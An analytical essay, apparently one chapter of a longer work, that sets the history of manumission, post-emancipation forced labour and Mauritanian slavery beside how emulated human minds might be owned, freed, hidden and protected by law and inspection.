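In *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, Moes (1960) argued that self-purchase could gradually end slavery, because slaves would pay more for their freedom than an owner could make by keeping them. He thought this had happened in Rome. One of his examples, which Fenoaltea later found to be untrue, was a planter who claimed that his slaves' payments had bought him twice as many replacements. Even if true, it would be an odd example of slavery declining, since the planter would have had more slaves than he started with.

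Many historians think manumission made slavery more stable. Koops takes this view of Rome. A historian quoted by Cole says that owners in Spanish Louisiana could offer freedom to obedient slaves and deny it to rebellious ones. A Virginia slave's chance of manumission fell from about one in ten in the 1790s to one in fifty in the 1850s, but Bodenhorn suggests that even these odds may have encouraged most slaves to work hard and behave. Virginia's lawmakers were less sure that freeing people was safe, and from 1806 they required anyone newly freed to leave the state within a year, though many stayed illegally.

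The effect of self-purchase depended largely on whether owners could replace the people who left. Romans bought captives and raised slaves' children, and Cuban planters kept importing Africans until the 1860s, so neither group ran short of workers when a small, steady number of slaves bought their freedom. In Cuba, self-purchase even helped the government delay abolition. Veeser describes how Spain freed young children and older slaves in 1870 and steered the rest towards self-purchase. In 1880 it renamed the remaining slaves "sponsored" workers, which Balboa Navarro calls the continuation of slavery under a new name. That system collapsed in 1886. However, Varella found that coartados were the most assertive of the slaves who took complaints to the síndicos. Their price and receipt, however unreliable, gave them something definite to demand.

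### Brazil from the free-birth law to the mass flights

Brazil stopped importing slaves soon after 1850, so Brazilian slaveholders could not replace people who left as easily as Cuban planters could. An 1871 law declared that children born to slave mothers would be free, but let the mother's owner keep them at work until they were 21. It also recognised slaves' right to keep savings and to buy their freedom at an appraised price. Anyone already enslaved who could not pay might remain a slave for life. Joaquim Nabuco, a lawyer who led the abolitionists, expected slavery to last until the 1930s under this law alone, according to the Wilson Center's *Slavery in Brazil*. An 1885 law freed slaves at 60, an age few reached, and let owners get rid of people too old to be useful.

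In 1887 slaves began to leave plantations in large groups. Congresso em Foco's *Lei Áurea* describes how abolitionist societies helped them reach provinces that had already ended slavery, such as Ceará. The army was supposed to keep order, but EBSCO notes that soldiers refused to stop the runaways. Many planters in São Paulo then freed their slaves, often on condition that they stay for the harvest. The province was also paying to bring over Italian workers, so these planters could expect to find labour without owning slaves.

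The escapes quickly destroyed the value of owning slaves. If a slave yields *s* a year, the interest rate is *r*, and the yearly risk of escape is *q*, the slave is worth about *s*/(*r* + *q*). At 10 percent interest, a slave who yields 100 a year is worth 1,000 when escape is impossible. If half the slaves escape each year, the value drops to about 167.

On 13 May 1888, Princess Isabel, who was ruling while her father was ill, signed a law that immediately freed the remaining 700,000 or so slaves and paid their owners nothing. Only nine members of the lower house had voted against it. Brazil's parliament was full of landowners, but by then many of them were giving up workers who had already left or soon would. Compensating owners for the rest would have been expensive, and the government had no soldiers willing to keep the slaves on the plantations while it raised the money.

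Some planters lost fortunes and could no longer borrow against their slaves, and they called the law unconstitutional. In November 1889 the army overthrew the monarchy, as Brown University Library's *Abolition* recounts. The new republic did not pay the former owners either, and in 1890 its finance minister ordered officials to burn the slave registers, partly to prevent compensation claims.

A government could easily apply the 1871 law to emulations by declaring every copy made after a certain date free. In Brazil, slavery would eventually have ended under that law when the last slaves died. But emulations do not die of old age, and owners would claim that a copy restored from a backup was an old slave waking up. If courts agreed, slavery could last as long as the files did. If courts instead treated every restart as a birth, owners would keep only the copies already running, which would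 become outdated within a few calendar months at Hanson's typical speed.

Mass flight would also hurt owners of emulations less, because they would still have the files of any that escaped. Owners would therefore have far more to lose from abolition than Brazil's planters had in 1888, and would probably fight it or demand compensation.

### A copy that buys itself

Suppose an owner runs 1,000 copies of one bookkeeper. Each costs 100 a year to run, and a bonus makes it careful enough to earn 101.5. The owner keeps 1 of the difference and the copy saves the other 0.5. At 5 percent interest, the owner's 1 a year is worth 20, so a copy must pay 20 for its freedom. After about 23 years, one copy has saved enough to pay and moves to a rented computer elsewhere. The owner uses the scan to start another copy on the empty machine, and again has 1,000 workers, plus the 20.

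A Cuban owner who freed a slave had to give up that slave's surplus or buy another slave. The bookkeeper's owner loses only the time it takes to start a replacement, and would profit even at a price of 0.2. If all 1,000 copies buy themselves, the owner collects 20,000 and can still have 1,000 slaves. The owner's main risk is that free bookkeepers with the same skills could compete for the same customers.

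This would make manumission an even better way to control workers than it was in Rome. In Findlay's model, the slave owner gains from the extra work but only breaks even on the sale, while an owner of emulations would gain from both. The owner could free the best performer every month and let the others meet a free version of themselves to prove that the offer was real.

To reduce the owner's workforce, a purchase would have to cover the scan and every backup as well. In this example, those files are worth the income from all 1,000 copies, or 20,000. A single copy saving 0.5 a year would need about 156 years to reach that sum, even with interest. The copies could pool their savings and pay after 23 years, if none accepted an offer to leave early. They would also need an honest inspector to search for hidden files, and in Valentina's case even the appraiser from the síndico's office was corrupt.

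When a copy had nearly finished paying, its owner could also erase the agreement by restoring the copy from a backup made before the bargain. To prevent this, somebody outside the owner's control would have to hold the savings and record which copy they belonged to.

The bonuses would probably shrink too. A skilled slave in Havana or Rome could bargain a little, because training a replacement took years. But if one bookkeeper will do equally careful work for a bonus of 0.1, the owner can copy that bookkeeper into all 1,000 jobs. Rival owners with similar bookkeepers will also cut their prices to win customers. When a copy's earnings fall from 101.5 to 101, any bonus has to come out of the 1 that the owner was keeping. If careful work depends on rewards, owners will still pay the smallest bonus that secures it.

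The table shows how long a copy would need to save the price of its freedom if the price stays the same and the copy can invest its savings as profitably as its owner could. The faster economy is the one Hanson expects. It doubles every month, and the price there is 0.12.

| Yearly bonus | Price of 20, at 5 percent interest | Price of 0.12, in the faster economy | The faster case in subjective time, at 1,000 times human speed |
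|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 years | 48 days | 130 years |
| 0.1 | 49 years | 105 days | 290 years |
| 0.01 | 95 years | 203 days | 555 years |

In the faster economy, a copy with a bonus of 0.5 might buy its freedom within the few subjective centuries that Hanson expects emulations to stay competitive. A copy with a bonus of 0.01 would probably become obsolete before it finished paying, and its owner would replace it with a new copy with no savings.

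## Forced labour after emancipation

Most of the people Britain freed in 1834 and the United States freed in 1865 kept working for former slaveholders, and many could not lawfully leave. The former slaveholders still owned the land, and in most places they also controlled the courts and the police.

### Apprenticeship in the British Caribbean

The 1833 act, as published by the Irish Statute Book, turned every registered slave aged six or over into an "apprenticed labourer" on 1 August 1834. Apprentices had to work for whoever would otherwise have been their owner. Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week without pay until 1840, and other apprentices had to serve until 1838. Employers could sell or bequeath the right to this labour, but not if doing so split up a family. Apprentices could buy out the rest of their term at an appraised price, even if the employer objected.

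Under the act, employers could no longer flog apprentices. Only special magistrates on government salaries could punish them, and the magistrates could not have women flogged. But the act also let colonial legislatures make rules against "indolence", vagrancy and escape from the colony. An apprentice who stayed away from work could be made to work the missing time after everyone else was free.

Jamaica had about 60 special magistrates for some 300,000 apprentices. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes how they relied on planters for hospitality while travelling their districts, and often took the planters' side. King's College London's *The apprenticeship system* reports that local magistrates, who were often planters themselves, also sentenced apprentices to flogging or the treadmill for refusing to work. *The West Indies in 1837* adds that some special magistrates illegally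 forced apprentices to make up the time they had spent in the workhouse. An employer could therefore have a worker locked up without losing any labour.

Lord Brougham had reluctantly accepted apprenticeship because he feared that sudden freedom would cause disorder. In Hansard's *HL Deb 20 February 1838*, he pointed out that the first day of apprenticeship had passed peacefully and asked the Lords to free the apprentices at once. Jamaica's assembly soon voted to end the system two years early. Griffith-Hughes explains that the assembly wanted to stop London from interfering, after the British government had put the island's prisons under the governor's control.

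Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people in 1834. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, point out that planters there owned and cultivated almost all the land. The planters did not expect freedom to raise their costs, because the freed people would have nowhere else to work. Data centre owners might accept the emancipation of emulated workers for the same reason.

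### Wages and the planters' power

When apprenticeship ended in August 1838, at least half the workers in many colonies left the plantations within weeks, and wages jumped. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their old level. Dippel and colleagues attribute the fall to laws that made it hard to live anywhere but on a plantation.

Many freed people lived in cottages on the estates and grew food on plots nearby. Planters and courts treated the cottage as part of a contract to work all year, including about 90 hours a week at harvest. A worker who left mid-season lost the cottage and the crops. According to a summary transcribed by UNB Libraries, the Barbados law that ended apprenticeship protected people from eviction only until 1 November 1838.

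Governments made it difficult for freed people to buy farms by keeping public land off the market or selling it only in large lots, and by banning them from pooling their money to buy an estate. Anyone who farmed empty land without permission risked prison. Local magistrates, many of them former overseers, treated setting foot on an abandoned estate as theft. Some colonies also restricted emigration and paid to bring in workers from India.

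To measure the effect of the planters' power, Dippel and colleagues collected yearly wages, imprisonments and exports for 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913. The price of sugar fell by three-quarters, which should have lowered wages, but wages and sugar prices show no correlation. They suspected that cheap sugar had also weakened the planters. They measured planters' power by sugar's share of exports, since small farmers grew much of what replaced it, and estimated the effects of planters' power and the sugar price on wages separately. The wage changes in the table are in log points, which can be added together and are close to percentages when small.

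| What happened to sugar | Effect of lower prices on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Total | Change in imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It remained the main export | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | None |
| It lost about half its share of exports | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 | −29 percent |
| It disappeared | −0.24 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −54 percent |

Sugar might have declined because workers were already gaining power, rather than the other way around. To check this, Dippel and colleagues repeated the estimates using only the part of the decline that soil and hurricanes could explain, and the results barely changed. In the Virgin Islands, where hurricanes ruined the plantations, wages relative to those in Barbados rose to about 2.7 times their earlier level within 20 years. The prison figures are weaker evidence, because they include ordinary criminals and leave out people whom planters controlled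 by threatening eviction.

These results fit the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in which workers with better alternatives are harder to coerce. Jamaica had 2,114 small freeholds in 1838 and 50,000 in 1860, largely because so many plantations had failed. Emulations would probably work in a booming industry, so their position would be more like that of workers in Barbados.

### Indentured workers from India

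John Gladstone, who received the largest compensation payment for freed slaves, was one of the first planters to look for replacement workers. In 1836 he asked a Calcutta firm for 100 labourers. Mangru, in *An overview of Indian Indentureship in Guyana, 1838-1917*, quotes the firm's reply that recruiting would be easy, since the workers were "perfectly ignorant of the place they agree to go to." The first two ships reached British Guiana in May 1838 with 396 people, and about 239,000 more had followed by 1917.

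Indentured workers normally signed on for five years. Once they arrived, labour and vagrancy laws made breaking the contract a crime, limited where they could go even in their free time, and kept them from taking complaints to the immigration office. Ono-George's *Coolies Containment and Resistance* quotes a British recruiting poster in Canton which promised that there was "no slavery wherever the British Flag flies" and said that workers could cancel their contracts after a year if they repaid four-fifths of the cost of their passage from China. Indenture ended only after a long campaign in India, where nationalists saw it as an insult to the country.

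An original who agreed to be scanned in return for years of labour would be in a similar position to these recruits, with little idea of what life after the scan would be like. But each recruit signed for only one person, whereas an original might sign for a million copies.

### The American South

Within months of the Confederacy's defeat, the southern states began passing laws, known as the Black Codes, to control freed people. Mississippi's, from November 1865, required every black worker to have written proof of a home or job each January. Anyone who quit before the end of a contract lost the year's wages. The law treated a black adult without work as a vagrant, who faced a fine of up to $50. If the vagrant did not pay within five days, the sheriff hired him out to whoever would pay the fine in return for the shortest period of work, which could put him back under a planter's control.

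The Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that was supposed to protect former slaves, overrode the vagrancy laws. But it always had fewer than 900 officials, and Sanga (2023) notes that a single agent might be responsible for 30,000 people. The Black Codes had little effect while federal troops occupied the South. After the troops left in the 1870s and planters regained power, many of the same laws came back.

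After emancipation, many black families became sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields for part of the crop and bought supplies on credit. If the crop didn't cover the debt, they owed the rest the next year. Forcing people to work off a debt is called peonage, and Congress had banned it in 1867. Alabama got around the ban by prosecuting workers for fraud if they took an advance and left without repaying it. The Supreme Court struck down the Alabama law in 1911, in an appeal by Alonzo Bailey, who had been convicted over a $15 advance.

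Court fines could bind people in the same way. Ed Rivers, an Alabama man convicted of petty theft, owed $58.75 in fines and costs. An employer paid, and Rivers agreed to work for him for nearly ten months at $6 a month. When Rivers quit, a court fined him one cent for breaking the agreement and added $87.05 in costs, so he had to sign up with another employer for more than 14 months. The Supreme Court ruled against this system in 1914.

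States also leased prisoners to mines, railways and plantations. A slaveholder lost a valuable asset when a slave died, but a company that leased convicts could ask the state for more. Alabama was the last state to stop, in 1928.

Other laws punished employers who hired away someone else's workers. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) describes John Bridges, a black man in North Carolina who quit over his wages in 1911. His former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court. In Alabama an employer could be guilty even if he did not know the worker was under contract.

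Naidu compared states and years with different maximum fines on white employers, which are easier to study than laws aimed at black workers because sheriffs enforced those laws as they pleased. Naidu had work histories going back as far as 1890 for 172 black farmers in one Arkansas county. Sharecroppers had an average 17 percent chance of moving in a given year, and a 10 percent higher fine cut that by about half a percentage point. (The abstract gives a much larger effect, which the article's estimates do not support.) Naidu calculates that doubling the fine would lower the chance to 12 percent, but the estimate uses the logarithm of the fine, so the figure should be closer to 13.5 percent. Across the South, a 10 percent higher fine lowered farm wages by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

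The Arkansas fine changed only twice in the period, and the survey covered only people still farming in the county in the 1930s, so it missed anyone who had gone north. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that the South was not a prison, and farm labourers hired by the day moved often. Naidu's results suggest that these fines made leaving harder but far from impossible.

The states also tried to keep out recruiters from elsewhere. Bernstein (1996), in *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War*, explains that laws on "emigrant agents" effectively banned recruiting workers for jobs in another state, and that the Supreme Court upheld them in 1900.

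### Whether the Thirteenth Amendment would cover an emulation

The Thirteenth Amendment, in force since December 1865, bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" in the United States, "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted." This exception was the legal basis for convict leasing. Unlike most of the Constitution, the amendment binds private individuals as well as governments.

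In the Slaughter-House Cases of 1873, the Supreme Court explained why the Thirteenth Amendment mentions servitude as well as slavery. If it had banned only slavery, former owners could have used long apprenticeships like those in the West Indies to get around it. This reasoning would help an emulation whose owner had renamed it an apprentice. But the Court also wrote that the word "involuntary" can "only apply to human beings." In 2012 a federal judge relied on that remark when dismissing a lawsuit brought on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld.

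A lawyer for an emulation could reply that the Court in 1873 was distinguishing servitude of people from legal burdens on property, and had no reason to think about copied brains. The amendment bans slavery without specifying who can be a slave. An emulation could also understand a contract, refuse to work and stand trial, none of which an orca can do. A judge who asked what voters understood the amendment to mean in 1865 would probably still rule against the emulation, but one who considered the amendment's purpose might rule in its favour. State laws that deny personhood to AI would not settle the matter, because the Constitution overrides them.

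A ban on involuntary servitude might not protect emulations from every threat to stop running them. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that, in criminal cases, involuntary servitude means work that someone compels through physical force or restraint, the law, or threats of these. An employer who threatened to pause an emulation for refusing to work might well be threatening physical restraint. But a company that stopped running an emulation because the emulation had not paid for its computer could say that it was only evicting a tenant.

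The exception for criminals would be worse for emulations than it was for leased convicts. If a court convicted one emulation, its owner might claim that every later copy was a convict too, though a court could answer that it had tried only one. A legislature could also make it a crime for an emulation to copy its own file to another computer, so that escaping would return it to forced labour.

### How a free emulation could be unable to leave

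Suppose the law frees an emulation that has a surplus of 1 a year but owes 20 for its scan. At 5 percent, the interest equals the whole surplus, so the debt never shrinks. If the emulation owed 25, the debt would grow every year. The law could require lenders to divide the cost of a scan among the copies. If a scan cost a million and had a million copies, each would owe 1 and could pay it off in little more than a year.

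The company that runs an emulation's computer would have the same power over it as a planter had over a family living in his cottage. If the company also employed the emulation, it could evict the emulation within seconds for quitting.

Hosts could agree not to take each other's emulations, or ask for a law that fined anyone who did. They might not need a law, because an emulation could not move at all if its file ran only on one company's software or if the contract treated the file as a trade secret. The sharecroppers in Naidu's study moved less often when the fines for hiring them away went up, but their employers had no comparable technical way to keep them.

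A host could also pause emulations that had no work. It would only have to stop the program, whereas Mississippi needed a sheriff, a court and an employer willing to pay the fine before it could turn an unemployed man into a forced labourer. The paused emulation could not look for another job or complain, and would not know that time was passing. Some free emulations might choose a pause over deletion, but at the speed Hanson expects, a pause of a few months could make their skills worthless.

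### Which rights would have made freedom real

Proposals for the rights of digital people disagree about whether digital people mainly need protection or independence. The essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that AI systems as capable as adult humans need the rights to choose their work, earn money, own property and make contracts, as well as protection from harm. Salib and Goldstein had proposed similar rights to make humans safer. One reader of the essay objected that stopping torture matters more than the right to start a business, and that many digital minds may be too limited to use economic rights.

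The British apprentices had some protection from harm, since their employers could no longer legally flog them, but they could not leave. After 1838 they could own property and make contracts, but these rights also fell short, because there was little land they could buy and planters used contracts to hold them. A right to make contracts is much safer for workers if breaking one can lead to a claim for money but not to prison, which is roughly what Bailey won in 1911. An emulation would need a similar rule against pausing, editing or deleting it for quitting.

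Freed people in the Caribbean did best where they could get land of their own. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* suggests letting AIs own the hardware they run on or choose who operates it. An emulation that saves 1 a year could not soon buy a computer, so choosing its operator would help it sooner. A group of emulations might buy a data centre together if the law let them pool their savings. Caribbean planters prevented freed people from pooling theirs.

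A right to leave would have to include a file that other hosts could run, the deletion of any copies left behind, and time to find somewhere to go. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the three months that Barbados allowed before eviction in just over two hours, which would cost the host only about 0.025 at a running cost of 100 a year. A public data centre that had to accept any emulation would give emulations an alternative to their employers, much as abandoned estates did for Jamaicans.

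Emulations could also lose these rights again, as black southerners did when planters regained power and brought back the labour laws. Economic rights alone would not give them a vote to prevent this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends starting work on the rights of digital beings before rapid technological change leaves too little time. Caribbean planters took about ten years to push wages back down, but hosts could set their terms from the start, in the contracts that the first originals sign.

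Copying could help emulations by making enforcement easier. The Freedmen's Bureau could not find enough agents, and Jamaica's magistrates dined with the planters they were supposed to police. A government could copy one honest inspector ten thousand times and run every copy on its own computers, though the copies would still need legal access to the machines where emulations worked.

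## Mauritania and forced labour hidden from the law

Mauritania, in north-west Africa, was the last country to abolish slavery. Its military government did so in 1981, after protests by El Hor, a movement of people from slave families. Some masters kept their slaves anyway, whereas planters in the Caribbean and the American South lost theirs and used contracts, fines and debts to keep the freed people working. In *Visit to Mauritania*, Obokata (2023), the United Nations' expert on slavery, found that some Mauritanians still inherited the status of slave.

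### Stronger laws and few convictions

The 1981 law defined slavery vaguely and set no punishment for it. It dealt with compensation for owners but offered nothing to the people they had enslaved. In 2007 Mauritania made slavery a crime, with 5 to 10 years in prison, and made it an offence for officials to ignore reports of it. But victims could not bring cases themselves, and prosecutors rarely did. A 2015 law raised the sentence to 10 to 20 years, let victims sue and promised them free legal aid. Mauritania then set up three special courts.

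The special courts were slow and mostly lenient. AFP's *Mauritania jails 3 for up to 20 years for slavery* reports that the court in Néma gave two men five years each in May 2016, and that prosecutions remained rare. Obokata found that prison sentences under the 2015 law had usually been between six months and two years. Officials often recorded reports of slavery as lesser offences, such as not paying a worker. The Néma court later sentenced two people to 20 years, but neither was in custody.

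According to the US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report*, Mauritania reported no prosecutions or convictions for hereditary slavery in the latest year, after nine prosecutions and five convictions the year before. The anti-slavery courts, which had mostly heard slander cases, had closed for six months while the government replaced them with a single new court.

The government's figures look better, but they cover more than slavery. UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Protection of the Rights of All* (2025) reports 103 convictions in 183 trafficking cases between 2017 and 2024. The Government of Mauritania's *National report submitted pursuant to Human Rights Council resolutions 5/1 and 16/21* (2025) lists 95 prison terms, 21 suspended sentences and 39 acquittals, but these figures are undated and include other human rights cases. In January 2026 Mauritania's delegation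 told a UN review that slavery had been eradicated and only its legacy remained, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2026).

Nobody knows how many people are still enslaved in Mauritania. iAbolish's *Slavery Report* cites an American estimate of 30,000 to 90,000 in 1993 and a Global Slavery Index estimate of 149,000 in 2023. The second figure also covers forced marriage and other abuses, so the difference does not show that slavery grew. Even if the number were only 30,000, five convictions in a year would be one for every 6,000 slaves.

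### Why the laws changed so little

Many of Mauritania's slaves are Haratine, whose Black ancestors were enslaved by the Beydane, the country's dominant Arab-Berber group. Some grow up in a master's household without learning to read and know no other life. A few told Obokata that they had found out they were slaves, and that slavery was illegal, only when their masters sent them away to hide from investigators. Masters also teach that "Paradise is under your master's foot", although the country's leading religious scholars have ruled that slavery is incompatible with Islam.

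Leaving is hard even for those who know the law. By law the state has owned all land since 1983, but many Haratine still need their master's permission to farm and reportedly lose their fields when they become free. They need identity papers for secondary school, formal jobs and voting, but masters seldom registered their births. Masters can therefore keep their workers after giving up ownership. The US Labor Department's *2023 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor* describes children born free who work beside their parents for former masters in return for food, money and lodging.

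Most ministers, judges and members of parliament are Beydane, the group that historically owned the Haratine, although Haratine and other Black Mauritanians probably outnumber the Beydane. Obokata heard that masters and their allies press the police and the courts to drop cases. Local leaders, who tend to be closer in rank to the masters than to the victims, settle many other cases privately. The police have often interviewed victims and the accused together, according to the *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report*.

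Since 2015, antislavery groups that have been registered for five years can take part in a case, but only after a victim has come to them, and at their own expense. Reporting slavery can also be dangerous. ProtectDefenders.eu's *Repression for those acting against slavery and racial discrimination* says that IRA, Mauritania's best-known abolitionist group, alleged in February 2026 that a household in the capital was holding an 11-year-old Haratine girl in servitude. The Media Foundation for West Africa's *Mauritania authorities crack down on protest over child exploitation case* reports that the special court dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence, and that prosecutors accused IRA's members of false claims and forgery the same day. In August a court jailed three IRA officials for four years in a case that began with that allegation, according to CRIDEM's *Mauritanie : trois militants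 des droits de l’Homme membres de l’IRA condamnés*. Even if the allegation was wrong, anyone who suspects a neighbour of keeping a slave now has a strong reason not to report it.

### How many people do forced labour

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, counts work as forced if a person has not freely agreed to it and does it under a penalty or threat. By its latest estimate, 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. RESPECT's *Global Facts and Figures on Forced Labour* (2022) says 3.9 million of them worked for governments, which leaves 23.7 million working for private employers and traffickers. The campaign group Walk Free, which helped to produce the estimate, adds 22 million people in forced marriages, and its *Global findings* gives a total of 49.6 million people in "modern slavery".

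The ILO and its partners had to combine several sources to produce these numbers. For most forced labour, they used household surveys in dozens of countries, in which people described their own work and that of close relatives. For sexual exploitation they used records of identified trafficking victims, and for forced labour imposed by governments they used published reports. They then extended the results to countries without surveys.

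Critics such as the lawyer Anne Gallagher have objected to this kind of extrapolation and to the breadth of the term "modern slavery". Forced labour is also hard to survey because it is rare. About 3.5 in every 1,000 people are forced labourers, so wrongly counting one free person in 1,000 would add nearly 8 million to the world total. A survey would also miss people whose masters answer the door. The Express Tribune reports that the total for modern slavery rose by 9.3 million between 2016 and 2021, but forced labour accounted for only 2.7 million of that, and better data may explain part of the rise.

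The ILO's estimate of profits depends on these counts. According to Just Style, the ILO puts yearly profit at nearly $10,000 per victim, up from $8,269 in 2014 after adjusting for inflation. For the 23.7 million people in privately imposed forced labour, that comes to about $236 billion. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from sexual exploitation, so the average is a poor guide to the profit from a herder or a maid. The ILO's figure mostly represents pay that exploiters kept from their workers, and an owner of hidden emulations would also want to keep their pay.

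### How big a computer a hidden emulation would need

Inspectors would find an emulated worker more easily if it ran on a warehouse full of computers than if it ran on one machine in a cellar. Published estimates of the computing power needed to run one emulation differ enormously, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. The table compares them with a server that holds eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres since 2023. Such a server does about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home. All but one of the estimates come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

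| What the emulation reproduces | Operations a second | Servers needed at human speed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | An eighth of one | About 1 kilowatt |
| The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 125 | 1.25 megawatts |
| A human-scale model, by the 2025 brain emulation report | 10¹⁹ | 1,250 | 12.5 megawatts |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 1.25 million | 12.5 gigawatts |
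| Chemistry within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 1.25 billion | More than three times the world's present supply |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | About 10²⁷ | Out of reach |

Most of the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected an emulation to need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. Even the low end is more than one server can do today. The 2025 report's estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes would also fill the fast memory of about 1,600 to 4,700 such servers. The simplest model in the table needs about 100 terabytes, which would fill about 160 servers, even though one chip could do its arithmetic.

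But if human emulations are a few decades away, as the Allen Institute thinks, their owners will have better computers. If performance and memory doubled every two and a half years, they would be about 1,000 times greater after 25 years. Simulating the firing of every neuron would then take an eighth of a server's processing power. Simulating the electrical activity within neurons would still take a data centre.

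An owner could also use a smaller computer by running the emulation slowly. But even if one of today's servers had enough memory, the 2025 report's model would take nearly three and a half years to experience a day on it, so it would be useless as an employee.

Inspectors could easily find a data centre through its large power supply and chip purchases, but they would still need to find out what the chips were doing. An emulation that drew 12.5 megawatts would use an eighth of a 100-megawatt site, and the owner could say the machines were running ordinary AI. Inspectors would need access to the software and logs at a few hundred sites, which a determined government could demand. If an emulation fitted on one machine, inspectors might have to search homes.

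### How anyone would find out

Many cases of forced labour come to light because someone escapes. In 2011 two enslaved Mauritanian brothers, Said and Yarg Ould Salem, escaped, and a court sentenced their master to two years in prison, the first conviction under the 2007 law. An emulation would have to escape over a network. If it took up one petabyte, sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take 93 days, and the owner would probably notice in that time. A short message would be much easier to smuggle out, perhaps inside a piece of work for a customer. But the emulation might not know where it was, and the owner could cut the connection or read everything before it was sent.

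A stolen copy of an emulated worker might not know that anything was wrong, because a thief could start it in a virtual office just like its usual one and give it the usual work. Like the Haratine who learned about slavery only when their masters hid them, the copy could not complain about a condition it had not discovered, so a law that relied on victims' complaints would not help it.

Neighbours and visitors notice a child who never goes to school. In a data centre, the nearest equivalent would be a technician who saw the logs, and a government could reward technicians for reporting. This could work well against companies, because hiding thousands of emulations would probably take several people, and any of them could talk. But somebody with one machine at home would need no staff, so there might be nobody to report them.

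The *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* notes that labour inspectors in Mauritania identified no possible victims, and that the government reported no victims from the more than 300 calls to the main hotline. The British navy intercepted fewer than one in ten captives, even though it knew what a slave ship looked like. Inspectors of private compute would have the harder task of recognising an emulation among other programs. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million machines hide an emulation, and an automatic test catches 99 percent of them but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. It would correctly flag 990 machines, along with about 100,000 whose owners are innocent.

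Governments increasingly ask companies to look for forced labour among their suppliers. Britain promised a law requiring this in November 2026, according to Freedom United's *UK promises law for corporate action against forced labor* (2026). A buyer of accounting or software could similarly require that all the work come from registered computers. The supplier would have to explain how its registered emulations had done so much, but it could credit the extra work to ordinary AI. Customers would also have no influence over an owner who used the emulations' work privately.

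Inspecting large sites and rewarding insiders look the most promising of these methods. Both work best when an emulation needs a data centre, or when an owner hides many emulations.

### Hanson's case for low wages

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines that an emulation costs $10 a year but that a minimum wage, or a limit on copying, keeps market wages at $100. Many people would then be tempted to copy workers into secret computers and torture them into working. Stopping this could require continual inspection of every object that might contain a computer. Hanson thinks it would be far more robust to remove the incentive by letting wages fall to near subsistence, where a slave would earn its owner almost nothing. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that business people might also evade a minimum wage with hidden copies of themselves.

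Let *w* be the market wage, *c* the cost of running an emulation, *q* the yearly chance of discovery and *F* the penalty. An owner who cares only about money, and can get free-quality work from a slave, will hide one if

*w* − *c* > *qF*.

With Hanson's figures, the left side is 90. If inspectors find 1 percent of hidden emulations a year, the penalty has to exceed 9,000 to deter the owner. If they find one in 6,000, it has to exceed 540,000. At a wage of 11, the left side falls to 1, and a penalty of just over 100 is enough at the 1 percent rate. Hanson is right that low wages would remove most of the incentive that inspectors would otherwise have to counter.

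They would do it at the expense of free emulations, though. If a million of them earned 11 instead of 100, together they would lose 89 million a year. A government could let the wage fall, leaving slaveholders a surplus of only 1, and use another tax to pay registered emulations an income. But copying would increase the number of emulations claiming that income, a problem Shulman and Bostrom warned about with a basic income.

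Mauritania also gives some reason to doubt that low wages are enough to end slavery. The country is poor and a free herder or maid earns very little, yet masters have kept slaves. The case partly fits Hanson's argument, since many masters now rely on dependent workers whom they do not formally own. But *w* − *c* leaves out the status and obedience that a household slave also provides. It also leaves out sexual abuse, which many Haratine women told Obokata they had suffered from their masters.

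### Owners who want something other than profit

Hanson told io9 that a thief might torture a stolen copy for its secrets, or gain power over the original just by threatening to. Other people might want revenge, or enjoy hurting someone who could not get away. Low wages would not deter them, and the cheap computing that pushes wages down would also make a victim cheaper to keep. Someone willing to pay 50 a year to torment an enemy would do it if the running cost were 10, but not if it were 100.

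Random inspection would also miss most of these owners. Suppose inspectors check 1 percent of machines a year and always recognise an emulation. An employer with 1,000 hidden copies on 1,000 separate machines would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of going undetected for a year, but a person with one copy on one machine would have a 90 percent chance of going undetected for ten years. If a billion people owned a capable machine and one in a million of them hid one copy on it, there would be 1,000 victims, and inspectors would find about ten in the first year.

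Protecting the files might help these victims more than inspection or low wages, because nobody can torture a copy without first getting hold of one. A scan could stay encrypted, with the key split between the emulation and a public registry, so that no one could start it alone. But an emulation has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the computer it runs on might be able to leak copies that the registry could not recover.
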